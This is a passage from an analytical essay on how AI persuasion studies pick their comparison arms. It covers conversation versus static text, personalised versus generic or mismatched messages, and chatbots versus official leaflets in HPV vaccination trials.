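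The first three arms in the table had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had expected the arms to become more persuasive from the top of the table to the bottom. The persuasive arms generally moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and only the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect.

The effect of the exchange itself is better isolated by comparing the direct conversation with the microtargeted message than with the generic one. The AI in the conversation knew the participant's age, party, religion and so on, and the microtargeted message used the same kind of information. The generic message lacked both this information and the back-and-forth. In this study the choice makes little difference, since the generic and microtargeted messages were about equally persuasive.

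Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the AI made the same case in each arm. They had GPT-4o summarise in one sentence what the AI had argued to each participant, and the summaries overlapped strongly across the arms. This suggests that the conversation didn't have a better main argument, although one-sentence summaries can't show whether it contained more facts.

These experiments were large enough to detect a gain of 3 points. Argyle and colleagues planned them to detect differences of 2 points between arms, and calculated afterwards that they could detect about 1.5. Being able to detect a difference usually means having an 80% chance of getting a significant result, which here implies a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points and a 95% interval of about 1 to 1.4 points either side of the estimate. If the true gain were 3 points, each experiment would have had about a 99% chance of getting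 a significant result.

However, 3 points may be the wrong gain to look for. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, static messages had effects of 6 to 7 points, and conversation increased the effect by roughly half. If conversation multiplies a message's effect instead of adding a fixed number of points, it would add only 1.2 to 2 points to a static effect of 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed a gain near 1.2 points. Their results are therefore good evidence against a 3-point gain in their setting, but weak evidence against the same proportional gain.

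Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result "contrasts sharply" with those of smaller studies, including Argyle and colleagues'. The contrast is less sharp given how much the conversations differed in length. Argyle and colleagues' participants spent at most a few minutes with the AI, while those in the British experiments spent nine minutes on average. If the amount of material affects persuasion, a shorter conversation should outperform a static message by less, so both results could be correct.

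### How much of the lead comes from the dose?

The dose is the amount of persuasive material a participant receives, in words, minutes or factual claims. In the first British experiment, GPT-4o sent about nine messages per conversation. Unless those messages averaged 22 words or fewer, participants in the conversation arm read more AI-written text than the 200 words in the static arm. The static message takes about a minute to read and had about 70% of the conversation's immediate effect.

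The number of claims gives a rough idea of how much of the conversations' lead the dose could explain. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the conversations would have needed about 10 more claims than the static message to account for GPT-4o's whole lead, and 12 more to account for GPT-4.5's. The conversations averaged only 5.6 claims. Even if the static message had contained none, that difference would account for 1.7 points, a little over half of GPT-4o's lead.

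This estimate suggests that something besides the number of claims contributed, but it can't show that the exchange did. The 5.6 is an average over many models, and the two models in the static comparison may have made more claims. The rate of 0.30 comes from comparing one kind of conversation with another, and a claim in a static text could have a larger or smaller effect. Analogies, moral appeals and other content without checkable claims may also persuade.

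Comparing people who stayed for more turns with people who left earlier is an unreliable way to measure the effect of conversation, because participants chose when to stop. Someone who finds the AI convincing may stay to hear more, and someone who finds it irritating may leave after two turns. The number of turns could then be strongly linked to opinion change even if the later turns had no effect.

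The motivational interview kept the exchange but removed the AI's arguments. Its weak results suggest that an exchange without arguments isn't very persuasive, though GPT-4 may just have been a poor interviewer. The results also don't show how much more persuasive arguments become when they are made in an exchange.

A nine-minute conversation with these models persuaded people more than a 200-word message did, at least immediately afterwards. The exchange itself could account for anything from very little to most of that 3-point lead. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have improved more in one format than in the other.

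### Designs that separate the exchange from the dose

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short text raises support for the driving charge by 6 points, a long text by 8 and a conversation as long as the long text by 9. The conversation's lead over the short text then splits into two parts:

conversation − short text = (conversation − long text) + (long text − short text) = 1 + 2

Two of the three points come from the dose and one from the exchange. A study without the long text would measure only the three-point total. Researchers can match the dose in several ways, but each leaves a different mismatch between the conversation and the text.

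| Comparison arm | What it equalises | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Static text as long as the average conversation | Average number of words | Claims, and how much people actually read |
| Short text with a minimum time on the page | Minutes | Words and claims |
| Static text with the same claims as the conversation | Factual content | Words and minutes |
| The AI's messages from another participant's conversation | Words and claims, person by person | Whether the messages answer the reader's own objections |
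| Conversation limited to the length of the short text | Words | Minutes, including waiting and typing |

Equal time is the easiest of these controls to arrange and probably the weakest. A reader who finishes 200 words in a minute and then has to wait eight more minutes has spent as long on the task as someone in a conversation, but the wait gives her no further arguments and may annoy her. Equal time is most useful for ruling out the explanation that people just need a few minutes to think.

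Using a static text as long as the average conversation is better than ignoring length, but it doesn't match the amount of text for each person, because conversations vary in length. Reusing transcripts solves this. Each reader receives everything the AI wrote to one participant who started with a similar opinion, so both arms contain exactly the same AI-written words. The replies may then seem odd because they answer questions the reader never asked. The comparison should partly capture this mismatch, since only a conversation can answer a person's own objections. However, a confusing text would exaggerate the benefit of conversation, so researchers should also include an edited version that reads as a normal essay.

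Many people would skim a 1,500-word essay but read the same material in short replies addressed to them, so even a perfectly matched text may not expose them to as much of the argument. The conversation would then have an advantage that comes from keeping people's attention. This advantage should count when measuring the overall effect of conversation, but not when testing whether responding to objections changes minds. Asking readers a few factual questions about the text afterwards would help separate the effect of attention from that of responding to objections.

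### Removing the exchange and keeping the AI

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used a control similar to several of these designs, but studied people's values instead of their policy opinions. Two hundred Americans gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire that measured how much weight they gave to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others.

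AI appeared only in the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. They had to send at least five messages or continue for ten minutes. The fourth group read a fixed AI text of about 350 words on the same screen, with the same "Thinking partner" label but no box for typing replies.

Compared with the fixed text, conversations with the three models shifted priorities towards personal goals by similar amounts, from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the differences from the fixed text had almost vanished.

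The control group also read AI-written text with an AI label, so neither the label nor exposure to such text can explain the result. A no-message control would not have ruled out either explanation. But the conversation groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time, and call for time-matched controls.

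Even with equal time, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the content also differed. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the chatbots could raise new ones. The shift may therefore have come from a new idea that would have been just as persuasive in a static text.

Rahman and colleagues checked whether participants who received more words from the chatbot shifted more, and found no sign that they did. This is weak evidence against a dose effect, because the check could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.1 points or more per 100 words, and the whole shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points. If the effect were just below that threshold, 400 extra words could produce the entire shift and the check could still miss it.

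The chatbots in the study also didn't argue for a side, so it provides little evidence of how much an exchange helps a chatbot that does. Rahman and colleagues cite a closer test, in which an interactive writing assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. This suggests that interaction helps somewhat when the content is equal. But people who write with an assistant put the argument into their own words, which may itself persuade them, and they don't do this when a chatbot argues with them.

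### When a larger dose is part of the comparison

Matching the dose is unnecessary for someone who only has to choose a format. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats in a randomised trial of whether AI messages make people more willing to get screened. A clinic deciding between a message and a chatbot needs to know how many patients would use the chatbot, but not which of its features works.

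In the British results, the conversation had an immediate effect of 8.80 points and the message 6.05. If everyone reads the message, and people who decline the conversation don't change their minds, at least 69% of people have to accept the conversation for it to match the message's overall effect (6.05/8.80). Based on the effects a month later, the figure is 95% (3.00/3.17). Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a paid survey would sustain long political discussions with an AI, so the short message could easily change more minds in practice, even if the conversation is more persuasive to those who have it.

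## What should personalised messages be compared with?

An AI that knows a reader's age, party or stated reasons can choose arguments to suit her. To find out whether this information makes the AI more persuasive, researchers need a comparison arm that lacks the information but otherwise matches the personalised arm. Many studies use a comparison arm that also differs in other ways.

The table shows four comparison arms with invented numbers. Support for the driving charge averages 58 among people who read a personalised message. A mismatched message is one the AI tailored to a different kind of person from its reader.

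| Comparison arm (invented data) | Average agreement | Gain from the personalised message (pp) | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 50.0 | 8.0 | Receiving a persuasive message at all, plus personalisation |
| Generic message | 57.5 | 0.5 | Giving the AI information about the reader |
| Single best message | 57.8 | 0.2 | Personalising instead of testing messages and sending everyone the winner |
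| Mismatched message | 55.0 | 3.0 | Tailoring to the right person instead of the wrong one |

A company that sells voter data could truthfully advertise the 8 points, although a message written without any data achieves 7.5 of them. The 3 points are easier to misread, because they combine a gain with a penalty:

personalised − mismatched = (personalised − generic) + (generic − mismatched) = 0.5 + 2.5

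Most of that difference comes from the mismatched message doing badly. Campaigns send mismatched messages only by accident, when their data are wrong. If a share e of a campaign's records is wrong, personalising changes average support by 0.5 × (1 − e) − 2.5 × e points. In this example, the benefit disappears once one record in six is wrong.

### Matched against mismatched

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, using GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT. In the first, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone ads written by GPT-3. In one pair, one ad was for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked which ad they found more effective on a scale running from one to the other. People who were one standard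 deviation more extraverted placed their mark 0.40 standard deviations closer to the extravert ad (interval 0.16 to 0.63). Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but the study detected none for agreeableness.

Matz and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could write ads that appeal to different personalities. They didn't test an ordinary ad, so their results can't show whether either personalised ad would beat one. They acknowledge that they can't directly tell whether their effects come from matched messages doing better or mismatched ones doing worse.

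Their last study did include generic ads. For each of 297 people, ChatGPT wrote one ad for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers, both tailored to the person's most pronounced trait. It also wrote five generic ads for each product. People whose first Rome ad was personalised rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people whose first was generic, and would pay $117 more for the trip (interval about $5 to $230). When the researchers compared each person's responses to the personalised and generic Rome ads, the gains were only 0.24 points and $58. The gains for sneakers were smaller and not statistically significant.

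Even the Rome result may not be due to personality alone. The generic ad that Matz and colleagues print as an example has about 70 words, while the three personalised ones have between 94 and 121. If the other ads differed in the same way, some people may have preferred the personalised ad because it told them more about Rome. A mismatched ad would have been a useful second comparison, since the same kind of prompt would probably have produced an ad about as long as the matched one.

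Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, treated mismatch as a matter of degree. (Microtargeting is the political term for tailoring messages to individuals or small groups.) They scored ads and readers on openness to experience, standardised both scores and took the distance between them:

mismatch = |reader's openness − ad's openness|

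Two of their four studies used real Facebook ads. In the others, GPT-3 or ChatGPT rewrote political ads for people high or low in openness. Participants rated how persuasive each ad was on a five-point scale. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points for the real ads, 0.03 for ChatGPT's and 0.01 (not significant) for GPT-3's. Removing a mismatch of two standard deviations would raise the rating of a ChatGPT ad by 0.06 points, or 1.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

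Simchon and colleagues estimate from a simulation that going from the median mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, and going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. They point out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But "persuaded" here means that a person's rating of the ad crosses the midpoint of the scale, which can happen without any change in their vote. The estimates also compare the matched ad with one that suits the reader less well, so a campaign that already sends an ad of middling openness, which is fairly close to most readers' own level, has less to gain.

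Both papers' abstracts call the alternative "non-personalized", although in most of these studies it was an ad tailored to a different personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later tested warnings about personality-tailored ads in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They describe their comparison as "targeted vs. non-targeted", which could mean either a generic or a mismatched message.

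### Three baselines in one experiment

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a single experiment with three of the four comparison arms. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four issues for 8,587 Americans. In the personalised arm, GPT-4 received one to nine of the reader's attributes, such as age, religion, occupation and party. It received incorrect attributes in the mismatched arm and no attributes in the generic arm. A control group read no message. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

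| Issue | Personalised minus no message (pp) | Personalised minus generic (pp) | Personalised minus mismatched (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 1.65 | −0.01 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | −4.65 | 3.08 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | −2.75 | 4.66 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | −0.66 | 0.27 |
| Average | 4.83 | −1.37 | 1.71 |

The results for NATO are the clearest example of how much the baseline matters. Personalised messages were significantly more persuasive than mismatched ones but significantly less persuasive than generic ones, which GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader. Researchers who used only mismatched messages as a control would have reported that microtargeting worked, even though personalising the messages made them less persuasive.

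On average, personalised messages did not differ significantly from either alternative. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points around the estimate of −1.37. Personalisation could therefore have helped a little, but a gain of 2 or 3 points would be hard to reconcile with these data. Results also varied so much between issues that four other issues might have produced a different average. Supplying more attributes made little difference, with an estimated gain of 0.13 points per attribute (p = 0.20).

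Hackenburg and Margetts call their generic arm the "best message" condition, which readers could confuse with the single best message. GPT-4 wrote these texts from a prompt without personal details, and nobody tested them beforehand to find the most persuasive one. The personalised messages therefore failed to beat untested first drafts, which are a lower standard than the label suggests.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who co-wrote the iPhone and Rome studies, warned in a published letter against treating the result as conclusive evidence that generative AI can't improve personalised persuasion. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes two arguments from the letter. The stronger one is that GPT-4 didn't personalise its messages enough. If a model receives someone's age and party but writes much the same text as it would have without them, the difference in persuasion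 between personalised and generic messages is near zero even if well-tailored messages work. The experiment's data support this argument. Participants who read a personalised message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say their message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

Hackenburg and Margetts accept this point and add that they never claimed personalisation can't work. The objection doesn't undermine their estimate of what happens when someone gives GPT-4 a list of attributes and asks it to use them, but we can learn little from that estimate about how people respond to messages that really suit them. To study that, a researcher would first have to check that readers can tell the personalised messages from the generic ones.

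The letter's other argument was that a null result was "expected" when messages were personalised with "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". Hackenburg and Margetts reply that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information. The reply is convincing for campaigns, but personality could still be a better guide to which arguments will persuade someone. To settle that, researchers would have to give the same model each kind of information separately in one experiment and compare both sets of messages with generic ones. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) proposes to classify such studies by design features that include the choice of data.

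### The single best message

A campaign can also test several messages and send the best-performing one to everyone. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used this as their baseline in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). Their messages were video ads, and they personalised by choosing an existing ad for each person instead of having an AI write one.

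In the first phase, more than 23,000 participants either watched one of many ads or received only basic information about a policy. The policies were universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. The researchers used the participants' answers to find the best ad overall and to train a model that predicted the best ad for each kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants saw the best ad overall, a random ad, an ad the model had chosen for them, or only the basic information. The second phase's new answers kept luck in the first phase from inflating the result for the best ad overall.

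Choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Using up to four characteristics brought no further gain. The 70% is a relative difference, so if the basic information given to the control group had already moved people in the direction of the ads, the figure would be smaller against a control group without that information.

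The advantage also depended on the task. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeting more than doubled the effect of the best immigration ad. Another experiment simulated a campaign that could raise different issues with different people. There, targeting did no better than showing everyone the same pretested ad, but it clearly beat a strategy with neither testing nor targeting. That strategy is much easier to beat, because a random ad may be weak for everybody. Some of targeting's lead over it could therefore come from showing people ads that are stronger in general, rather than ads that suit them individually.

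The more messages differ in quality, the harder it is for personalised messages to beat the single best one. Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the differences between ads in Simchon and colleagues' data were far larger than the effect of personalisation. A campaign with those ads would have gained more by finding a good one than by matching each to the right personality.

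### A personalised AI against an uninformed human

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues) compared a personalised AI with a human who had no information about their opponent. The 900 American participants took part in 600 debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each faced GPT-4 or another participant on one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned the sides at random. Both debaters wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, which took ten minutes in all. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

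Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues report the odds of ending up with higher agreement with the opponent's side, compared with a debate between two people without personal information.

| Opponent | Without personal information (95% interval) | With personal information (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 (baseline) | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.23) |
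| GPT-4 | 1.22 (0.84 to 1.77) | 1.81 (1.26 to 2.61) |

The paper's headline is the 1.81, an increase of 81.2% in the odds. It compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it changes the author and the information at once. The table allows a split, in which the steps multiply because they are odds:

1.81 = 1.22 × 1.49

Replacing the human with a generic GPT-4 raises the odds by 22%, which is not significant (p = .30). Salvi and colleagues report that giving GPT-4 personal information raises them by a further 49%, which is significant (p = .04) and implies a 95% interval from about 2% to 117%. Personalisation therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the combined increase in log odds, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

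The split looks different if the human receives the information first. The odds then fall to 0.84, and replacing the informed human with an informed GPT-4 multiplies them by 2.15. GPT-4's advantage over people was 22% when neither had personal information and 115% when both had it. Human debaters got no extra time to read the data and may have made little use of it, so the comparison between informed opponents doesn't show how well people can personalise when they have time to prepare.

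Salvi and colleagues also report their headline result as GPT-4 being more persuasive "64.4% of the time". This is the odds ratio of 1.81 converted to a probability, 1.81/(1 + 1.81). It leaves out cases in which GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive, and it isn't the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

In a simpler analysis in the paper, the personalised AI's lead over the uninformed human was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 0–100 scale (interval 3 to 15). Participants moved less than 9 points towards the AI's side, however, because part of the lead comes from movement away from the human opponent's side. In every condition except the personalised AI, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend, perhaps because arguing for a position makes it more convincing. Without a control group that held no debate, it is impossible to tell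 how much of the movement came from arguing and how much from the opponent.

### A generic chatbot already tailors its replies

A generic letter can't react to its reader, but a generic chatbot can. If someone tells it that she drives into the city because there is no bus, it can talk about buses in its next message, although nobody gave it any data about her. Comparing a personalised chatbot with a generic one therefore measures only the benefit of having information in advance. The full effect of tailoring is larger:

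personalised chat − untailored chat = (personalised chat − generic chat) + (generic chat − untailored chat)

An untailored chat would have to ignore what the participant writes. Researchers could approximate one with the reused transcripts that match the dose between a conversation and a text. Here, the transcripts would be the conversational equivalent of a mismatched message.

The most precise estimate of the first bracket comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with British participants. Personalisation made conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with an effect of 8.5 points for conversations without it. That is a gain of about 5%. The estimate is an average over three methods, weighted by precision:

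- **Prompting.** The AI's instructions included the participant's first rating of the issue and her written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on earlier conversations together with those ratings and explanations, plus nine details such as age, gender and party.
- **Reward model.** A second model, trained with all of this information, predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade this participant most, and the chatbot sent that one.

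No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. This makes it less likely that the small average is due only to weak prompting, the objection that Teeny and Matz raised against the GPT-4 messages. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people respond to the same arguments in broadly similar ways, so personalising them would add little.

Another possible reason is that the baseline was adaptive. The advance information included participants' own explanations of their views, which people tend to give early in a conversation anyway, so a generic chatbot could learn them within a turn or two. Similarly, even the generic replies in the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment answered a post in which the user had set out their reasons, and personalised replies won only slightly more deltas. But adaptation can't be the whole explanation. Argyle and colleagues tested single messages, which give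 the AI no chance to adapt, and the customised ones were still not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones.

The generic AI had less opportunity to learn about participants in the debates than in the British experiments. Both sides wrote their opening statements before they could respond to each other, and participants defended assigned positions, so what they wrote may have revealed little about their own reasons. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences per stage, so choosing the right argument could matter more than in a long conversation that covers a dozen. Personal information may therefore have been more valuable in the debates.

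Chance could explain much of the gap too. If the 9-point lead in the debates divides in the same proportions as the odds, the personal information accounts for about 6 points, with a standard error of almost 3. When the error is that large, an estimate is significant only if it is close to 6 points or more. If the true gain were 0.43 points, a significant estimate would be at least 13 times that.

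## Does AI persuade better than the material people already get?

The practical baseline is whatever people would read, watch or search for without the AI. In politics, this is often a campaign advertisement, though a voter who asks a chatbot about a policy could also have used a search engine. A health agency considering a chatbot usually has a leaflet already. The chatbot can look impressive compared with no message and still be a poor investment if the leaflet works just as well.

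This baseline is hard to set up because people don't always see the material available to them. Anyone can read official vaccine advice online, but hesitant parents may never open the page. An experimenter who shows it to them is testing the advice under more favorable conditions than usual.

### Two chatbots and a government leaflet

Sharper evidence on this question comes from vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and several other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had it. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, from 0 to 100, and averaged 27. About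 a week later they entered one of four arms, each with 324 or 325 people:

- **No message.** Parents went straight to the questions.
- **Leaflet.** They read 589 to 680 words from their own country's health authority, which stayed on screen for at least three minutes.
- **Default chatbot.** They talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and wrote in its usual style, often with bullet points.
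- **Conversational chatbot.** This was the same, except that GPT-4o could use no more than three sentences per message.

Both chatbots also received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The leaflet was the same for everyone in a country.

| Effect against no message (pp, 95% interval) | Straight afterwards | Cohen's d | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 0.53 | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
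| Default chatbot | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 0.48 | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 0.33 | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

These results could be reported as showing that three minutes with a chatbot makes parents more willing to vaccinate, which is true compared with no message, or that a chatbot is no more persuasive than a leaflet.

The default chatbot was 1.35 points less persuasive than the leaflet, but the interval runs from 5.9 points less to 3.2 points more. Its effect could therefore have been anywhere from a little over half the leaflet's to a quarter larger. The conversational chatbot was significantly less persuasive than the leaflet, by 5.1 points (0.7 to 9.4). It wrote only 373 words on average, against 821 for the default chatbot, and this may explain some of the gap.

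The trial tested whether a chatbot could replace a leaflet, not whether it adds anything to one, because nobody received both. An agency that plans to put a chatbot on its existing website needs a trial with an arm that gets both the chatbot and the existing material. *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University Students* (2025), a registered trial on the same vaccine, has a suitable design, with separate arms for a chatbot, educational videos, the two together and no intervention.

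After 45 days, only the leaflet group still differed significantly from the no-message group. In *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Scheffler reports that Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, concludes that the leaflet's effect "actually lasted longer". The evidence for that is thin, because the default chatbot group's difference from the no-message group narrowly missed significance (p = .053), and the chatbot group was 2.2 points behind the leaflet group, with an interval from 6.1 points behind to 1.8 ahead. It's safer to say the leaflet's effect lasted at least about as well as the chatbot's.

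None of the interventions detectably increased vaccination itself, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase. By day 45, the odds that a parent reported a vaccinated child were 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot as with no message (interval 0.89 to 3.31).

Guntuku also told Scheffler that "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." Whether it is fair depends on what the parents would otherwise have done. All of them could already have read the official advice, and they still averaged 27 out of 100. If a parent would never open that page, no message is the realistic baseline, and the 12 points are a fair estimate of what a chatbot would gain. The comparison with the leaflet is the right one for an agency that can get parents to see either the page or the chatbot.

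### Parents who left before the end

More parents dropped out of the chatbot arms. Only 81% of each chatbot group gave a final rating, compared with 87% of the leaflet group and 90% of the no-message group. In the default chatbot arm, 262 parents gave the rating and 62 didn't, compared with 290 and 34 in the no-message group, an odds ratio of about 0.5. The ratio was almost the same for the conversational chatbot. Most of the difference came from parents who opened the survey but left before finishing the chat and the question after it. In the chatbot arms, 39 and 33 parents left at this stage, compared with 11 with no message and 9 with the leaflet.

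Unequal dropout like this can make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. To deal with this, Sehgal and colleagues kept all 1,297 parents in their assigned arms and filled in the missing answers by multiple imputation. They created 50 completed versions of the data, each with plausible values for the missing answers based on people with similar characteristics. They then combined the results and widened the intervals to reflect uncertainty about the missing answers. Keeping everyone departed from their original plan to exclude people who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast.

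The researchers also repeated the main analysis twice, once giving more weight to respondents who resembled the dropouts and once using only complete, good-quality responses, and reached the same conclusions. Parents who dropped out had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general, but not significantly less likely to plan on this vaccine.

All of these methods assume that the parents who left would have answered much like similar parents who stayed. That assumption fails if something about the chat drove them away. A more pessimistic assumption is that no intervention had any effect on people who didn't answer. Multiplying each effect by the share who answered gives roughly 11.7 points for the leaflet, 9.8 for the default chatbot and 6.8 for the conversational one. The chatbots still do clearly better than no intervention, but the leaflet's lead over the default chatbot grows from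 1.3 to 1.9 points. An agency may find these figures more useful than the imputed ones, since a parent who closes the chat window probably hasn't changed her mind.

### A larger American trial

Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier report by Xu and colleagues, in which a GPT-4-based chatbot raised American parents' intentions more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Parents answered the outcome questions in the same session, and they had spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure. It was therefore unclear whether the chatbot had a larger effect because its arguments were better or because parents spent more time with it.

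The latest version of that work no longer shows a clear advantage for either AI or existing material. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes an October 2025 trial with 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Participants either talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read the CDC brochure, or had a placebo conversation with the AI. They gave separate ratings of their intent to vaccinate sons and daughters. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the reported p-values.

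| | Chatbot minus placebo conversation (pp) | Brochure minus placebo conversation (pp) | Chatbot minus brochure (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sons | 9.7 (6.9 to 12.6) | 8.0 (4.8 to 11.3) | 1.7 (−1.3 to 4.7) |
| Daughters | 7.7 (5.0 to 10.5) | 5.5 (2.5 to 8.5) | 2.2 (−0.6 to 5.0) |

The chatbot is slightly ahead here and slightly behind in the smaller trial, but the two results are compatible. Averaging the sons' and daughters' figures, then combining them with the default chatbot's result, weighted by precision, puts the chatbot about 1 point ahead of official material, with an interval from roughly −1.4 to 3.5. This is only a rough summary because the samples and models differed, but it makes a large advantage for the chatbot unlikely, at least with models of that generation.

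Dropout followed a different pattern in this trial, at 11.9% with the persuasive chatbot, 14.2% with the brochure and 5.1% in the control group. Since the control group also chatted with an AI, a dislike of chatbots can't explain why the other two groups lost more people. The subject, or the pressure to vaccinate, seems a more likely reason. The results held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had kept their original intentions.

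The averages may hide a difference in how the two formats work. The chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce very large increases, of more than 30 points. Perhaps it occasionally resolves the one worry holding someone back, which a general brochure might not mention. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, so the finding needs to be tested on new data.

A leaflet also has the practical advantage that experts can check it once. In the American trial, a separate AI model with web search checked all 15,559 claims the chatbot made and rated only 0.4% of them, or about 60, medically inaccurate.

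### A chatbot with reminders in Chinese schools

A school trial in China had much more striking results. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Parents of girls in half the classes had two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on a database of official information. By the end, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 in the control group. Adjusted for differences between the groups, the rate in the chatbot group was 3.85 times as high (2.48 to 5.97).

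Scheffler describes this as a comparison with no intervention. Hou and colleagues call it "usual care", meaning whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already going on. In a sense this is the most realistic baseline, because it leaves people's lives as they were. But it doesn't ensure that anyone in the control group read anything about the vaccine, so it can't show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well as the AI.

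Coordinators also sent the chatbot group a link to the chatbot every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have raised interest in the vaccine by themselves. Consistent with this, parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional, compared with 17.6% of the control group. Because the chatbot group acted differently without being more willing to vaccinate, the intervention looks more like a prompt or practical help than persuasion. The chatbot could tell parents where to get the vaccine and how to book, which may have been what many of them needed.

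A control group that received a link to an official web page every four days would have separated the chatbot's effect from that of the reminders. If bookings in that group had also reached 7%, the chatbot would have added nothing to the effect of a text message.

### Should both sides get equal time?

Sehgal and colleagues required parents to spend at least three minutes with either format, to avoid the unequal times in Xu and colleagues' earlier comparison. Parents still spent 69 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet. Some of the extra time probably went on typing, as parents wrote 63 words on average. They also had more words to read with the chatbot, but weren't more persuaded by it.

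For an agency choosing between formats, though, any extra time people choose to spend with a chatbot is one of the chatbot's benefits, so equalising time could understate its effect.

A minimum time can also favour the leaflet. Someone who would have glanced at the CDC page for 20 seconds has to keep it open for three minutes. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, a fuller version of Scheffler's article, reports the researchers' caution that this may overstate the effect of written material in real life. The same rule favours a chatbot that people would have closed after one message. In the Chinese trial, which had no minimum, a typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Three minutes is therefore a realistic length for a chat about this vaccine, but none of the three trials shows how long parents would spend on a leaflet without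 a minimum.

For an agency, the fairest rule may be to set no minimum, send each person an invitation to one format, and measure everyone invited. Suppose, with invented shares, that 20% of parents would read the leaflet properly and 25% would talk to the chatbot. With the immediate effects from Sehgal and colleagues' trial, and no effect on anyone else, the average gains per invitation would be

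leaflet: 0.20 × 13.5 = 2.7 points

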